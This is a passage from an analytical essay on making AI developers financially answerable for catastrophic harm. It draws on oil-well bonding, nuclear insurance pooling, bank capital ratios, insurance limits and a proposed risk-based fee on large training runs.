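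Small producers objected to the cost. According to the House Research Organization of the Texas legislature, supporters of a bill to change the rule argued in 2003 that many small producers could not get bonds at a reasonable price. Some of those producers may have been too risky to insure, while others may have been safe but turned away because checking them would have cost bond issuers more than the bond would earn.

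### Bonds that were too small

The federal government also required bonds for wells on its land, but did not raise the minimum amounts for more than 60 years. A company could cover all its wells nationwide with a single $150,000 bond, an amount set in 1951. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025), a budget watchdog, cites an official finding that bonds averaged $2,122 per well in 2019. Cleaning up a well cost $71,000 on average, so the bond covered only 3% of the cost, and a company that abandoned an average well without cleaning it up would save nearly $69,000.

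In June 2024 the government raised the minimums to $150,000 for one lease and $500,000 for all of a company's wells in one state. Based on figures in a Taxpayers for Common Sense update (2026), $500,000 would pay to clean up about seven wells. Cleaning up 100 wells would cost $7.1 million, so a company with that many in one state would leave $6.6 million unsecured unless the government used its power to demand more. Congress had already set aside $4.7 billion of public money for abandoned wells.

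Large companies can also leave environmental costs unpaid. *Fueling Failure*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen on large oil and gas bankruptcies from 2018 to 2020, found that the companies had $281 million in bonds to cover environmental liabilities they estimated at $1.6 billion.

Even the Texas rule has not kept up. By April 2026 the state had a record backlog of more than 11,000 abandoned wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). This does not contradict Boomhower, who measured how many wells departing firms left behind in the years around 2002. But Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* points out that state law fixes the amount of the bond, so the regulator cannot raise it. An AI law that set a dollar amount would have the same weakness, and AI changes much faster than the cost of plugging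 a well.

Utah now sets bonds for oil well cleanup by risk, under a rule described in the Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026). The rule ties the amount to a company's production and to how many of its wells are likely to be abandoned, so companies with many low-producing wells must post more and safer ones can pay lower rates. This is close to a capital requirement, and it relies on the state being able to count low-producing wells. An old well that produces little oil will soon earn too little to pay for its own cleanup. Regulators have no similar count to tell them which AI models are close to causing a disaster.

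### Nuclear operators share the bill

American nuclear plants have had compulsory insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover for harm to the public:

- Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance.
- If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 covered reactors each pay an equal share of the rest, up to $158 million per reactor. A surcharge of 5% can raise this to about $166 million.

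Together the layers provide about $16.3 billion for one accident. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to pay more. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima accident, which involved three reactors, has exceeded $90 billion. The industry would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident in the United States.

The second layer is money that the owners promise to pay but do not hold in advance. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take over six years. This costs the industry less than setting aside $15 billion, but it depends on the owners still being solvent after the accident.

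The incentives are weaker than the size of the fund suggests. An operator whose reactor causes $10 billion of damage pays about $100 million per reactor toward the second layer, the same as operators whose reactors caused none. It also loses its reactor, which may be a stronger deterrent. Private insurance costs an average of $1.5 million a year per site, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants. That premium is 0.3% of the cover, so it could double without giving an operator much reason to change how it runs a plant.

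Insurers have never had to pay out more than the first layer. The most expensive accident so far, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost them about $71 million. They were already paying evacuated families while the accident was going on, so the scheme has compensated victims quickly. It is much harder to tell whether it made plants safer, because every commercial reactor had the insurance and the government inspected them all. There are no uninsured reactors to compare them with, whereas Texas had unbonded firms.

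Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, treats the scheme as a successful precedent. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argues that insurers can help develop safer designs when the risks are large and uncertain, though they cannot replace regulators. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a similar structure for AI, in which private companies would pay for the first losses and the government for the rest. In return, the government could demand better security and charge developers a premium.

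Sharing losses might give AI developers a stronger incentive to monitor one another than it gives reactor owners, because there are fewer developers. If five developers shared a loss of $20 billion equally, each would pay $4 billion.

### How much AI developers have to lose

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether AI developers could pay damages of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for a single company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Each has net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. The answer was less certain for the companies that mainly develop AI:

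| Developer, mid-2025 | Revenue | Value put on it by investors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $3.7 billion in 2024; $13 billion expected in 2025 | $300 billion |
| Anthropic | About $2 billion a year | About $60 billion |
| xAI | About $0.1 billion a year | $80 billion |
| Mistral | About $0.03 billion a year | About $6 billion |

These companies have since grown much larger. At the rate Epoch AI estimated for July to September 2026, Anthropic would spend $20 billion on compute and infrastructure in about six months. But a company that can raise and spend $20 billion doesn't necessarily have $20 billion to pay victims.

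A company's valuation is what investors think its future profits are worth, so a disaster that led to $20 billion of damages would lower it sharply and could wipe it out just when victims needed the money. In 2025 much of what these startups owned was software, reputation and the knowledge of their staff, which would fetch little in a bankruptcy. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the staff could leave. Trout thought that OpenAI and Anthropic might raise the money from investors, but that most of the smaller startups would fail.

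A minimum asset requirement of $20 billion would therefore have the drawback Shavell describes. It would exclude Mistral, whose models might be fairly harmless, and leave Alphabet free to build almost anything. Compulsory insurance would exclude fewer small developers, especially if the required coverage depended on the model.

### What a bank's equity ratio would do

A rule copied directly from banking would require a developer's shareholders to fund at least a set share of its assets. Take a hypothetical developer with $50 billion of assets, $40 billion of it from shareholders and $10 billion borrowed. It wants another $10 billion of chips:

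| How it gets the chips | Shareholders' funds | Total assets | Equity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells new shares | $50 billion | $60 billion | 83% |
| Sells bonds or borrows from a bank | $40 billion | $60 billion | 67% |
| Rents them by the hour from a cloud company | $40 billion | $50 billion | 80% |

(A long lease can count as a debt and lower the ratio, much as borrowing does.)

Suppose regulators required a ratio of 25%, far above the 3% leverage ratio for banks. With $40 billion from shareholders, this developer could have up to $160 billion of assets, so it could borrow another $110 billion under the rule. The rule would mainly restrict developers that had borrowed heavily, for example to build data centers.

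The ratio would also give little warning of trouble. OpenAI's 2024 projections implied that it could lose as much as $14 billion in 2026. If the hypothetical developer lost that much every year and raised no new money, its ratio would be 72% after one year and 55% after two. It would become insolvent during the third year, only a few months after first breaching the 25% rule.

### A requirement the size of the harm

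A requirement could instead match the harm that a model might do. Suppose that money kept in safe bonds earns 8 percentage points less than investors expect, as in the earlier example of a revenue reserve:

| Possible harm | Yearly cost of holding that much |
|---|---|
| $1 billion, the property damage that counts as a catastrophe in California law | $80 million |
| $20 billion, about the most that insurers will cover | $1.6 billion |
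| $16 trillion, an estimate of what COVID-19 cost the United States | $1.3 trillion |

The leading developers could afford the first. The second would cost about 4% of Anthropic's annual spending on compute and infrastructure, at its rate for the third quarter of 2026. No company could meet the third. American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to absorb losses, less than a tenth of the amount.

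A requirement that developers can meet is therefore far too small to pay for the worst disasters, and one large enough to pay for them would in practice ban the activity. The smaller requirement's shortfall is not in itself a reason to reject it, because the best minimum in Shavell's model is below the possible harm. But in the first example, the measure was worth buying only for a firm with at least 60% of the possible harm at stake, and $20 billion is about 0.1% of $16 trillion.

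### Bank loans for data centers

Bank capital rules already affect AI developers in a small way, because banks lend money to build data centers. At a required ratio of 10.5%, a bank that lends $10 billion to a company without a credit rating must hold $1.05 billion of capital against the loan, and it can't use that capital to support other loans.

If regulators raised the ratio by one point, the bank would need another $100 million from shareholders. With shareholders expecting a return 8 points higher than depositors do, this would add 0.08 points to the loan's interest rate, or $8 million a year. That is unlikely to stop the construction of a $10 billion data center. The builder could also sell bonds or borrow from an investment fund instead.

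A bank needs the same capital for a data center loan whether the chips will train a dangerous model or recommend films, because the loan's risk weight doesn't depend on what the models might do. The bank might even prefer to lend to a more reckless developer if it expects that developer to earn more.

The larger danger is that losses on AI could weaken banks. If a bank with only the minimum required capital lost $1 billion on data-center loans, it would have to raise new capital or cut its other company loans by several billion dollars. A collapse in AI spending could therefore reduce credit for firms that have nothing to do with AI.

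### What insurers will cover

Trout reports that insurance brokers in 2025 expected existing policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far, such as a chatbot giving false information. Many policies did not mention AI, so insurers could have to pay for risks they had not priced. As losses rose, more insurers added AI exclusions to their policies. Verisk, which supplies standard wording to American insurers, was preparing new exclusions for generative AI in November 2025.

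Catastrophes were already largely uninsured. Policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what a company can claim for any one event. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reduces the usual tests of whether a risk is insurable to six. They include whether losses are random, whether insurers can assess them, whether the largest loss has a limit, and whether both sides can accept the premium. Ordinary chatbot errors can pass these tests, but an attack by an AI system on thousands of companies at once probably fails at least two, because nobody knows how likely it is or how large the loss could be.

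A law requiring developers to buy insurance would not by itself make insurers good at judging developers. Trout argues against a broad requirement that covers ordinary accidents, since developers already lose customers over those. He prefers a narrow requirement for catastrophes, with a single specialist insurer that the developers own together. Competing insurers might cut prices to win business and overlook warning signs. Trout would also stop a developer from using an insurer it owns alone, because that insurer would have little reason to be strict with its only customer.

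Gabriel Weil, whose plan for compulsory insurance is described earlier, would have the insurance pay only after the developer had used up its own assets. The developer would still stand to lose all of those assets, which avoids the problem in the last row of the table on insurance. But the insurer would still need to see how careful the developer is. A developer with $5 billion in assets and $15 billion of cover has only a quarter of the total at stake, so the insurer would have to supply the rest of the incentive to take care through its premiums and conditions.

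### Would $20 billion in cash change anything?

Trout doubts that being judgment-proof is the main problem for the leading developers. He thinks that if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash in case of a major accident, their chief executives, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, would not behave much differently. In his view, competition matters more, because the leaders of these companies believe that the first to build much more powerful AI could win an enormous market or even decide humanity's future.

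Trout's example is an intuition rather than evidence, and it assumes that the requirement stays the same whatever the company does. Suppose a safety measure reduced the yearly chance of losing the $20 billion from 1% to 0.5%, saving the company an expected $100 million a year. If the measure also persuaded a regulator to halve the requirement to $10 billion, the company would save $800 million a year in forgone returns, whether or not an accident would have happened. The example is therefore a better argument against a fixed sum than against one that depends on risk.

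Even $800 million may not be enough if safety work delays a release and a competitor takes the customers. But the simple judgment-proof model leaves out future profits, which an accident could also destroy. A company that investors value at $300 billion has more to lose than its cash. It is unknown which effect is stronger, and the Texas results don't show this, because few small oil producers were competing for a market of that size.

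### Charging for risk in advance

The threat of losing money held against harm cannot deter a developer from risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to claim the money and the owners would lose everything anyway. The threat would also do almost nothing to deter a developer from risking a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) describes a proposal by Weil that courts award extra damages for harm that tends to accompany uninsurable risks. This would penalize smaller accidents that warn of larger ones. Suppose a developer has a 0.01% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $100 million. If it also has a 10% chance each year of a smaller accident of the same kind, adding $1 billion to the damages for that accident would add $100 million to its expected payments. A large developer could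 pay $1 billion, so the penalty would deter it.

Trout objects that courts have never used extra damages in this way and that doing so might be unconstitutional. Warning accidents may be hard to identify, and judges and juries would have to guess how closely they are related to a catastrophe. A developer might also decide to invest in good lawyers rather than safety research.

His own proposal is a government fee for each large training run, based on the estimated risk. The developer pays before any harm occurs, so the fee can influence its decision even if the disaster would leave nobody to compensate. If a run had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million, and halving the risk would save the developer $50 million. For extinction, the fee is in effect a tax on dangerous activity, because the government couldn't pay for the harm either.

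To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers. Each would estimate the risks and predict how the others would answer. Those whose answers were more common than the group predicted would receive larger payments. This is meant to make honest answers the most profitable if most others are honest. Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests leaving a developer's answers out when calculating its own fee and making sure most of the experts are independent.

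The fee could be badly wrong, because there is no record of disasters to check the experts' estimates against. If they put the chance at one in 100 instead of one in 10,000, the fee for the same training run would rise from $100 million to $10 billion.

Trout's fee would also depend on compute, since only developers above a threshold of "effective compute" would pay it. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by an estimate of how efficient the training methods are, and estimates of how fast those methods improve vary widely. A run of 10²⁶ operations would count as 9 × 10²⁶ after two years if efficiency tripled each year, but as 10²⁸ if it rose tenfold each year. The agency's choice of rate would therefore determine which developers had to pay.
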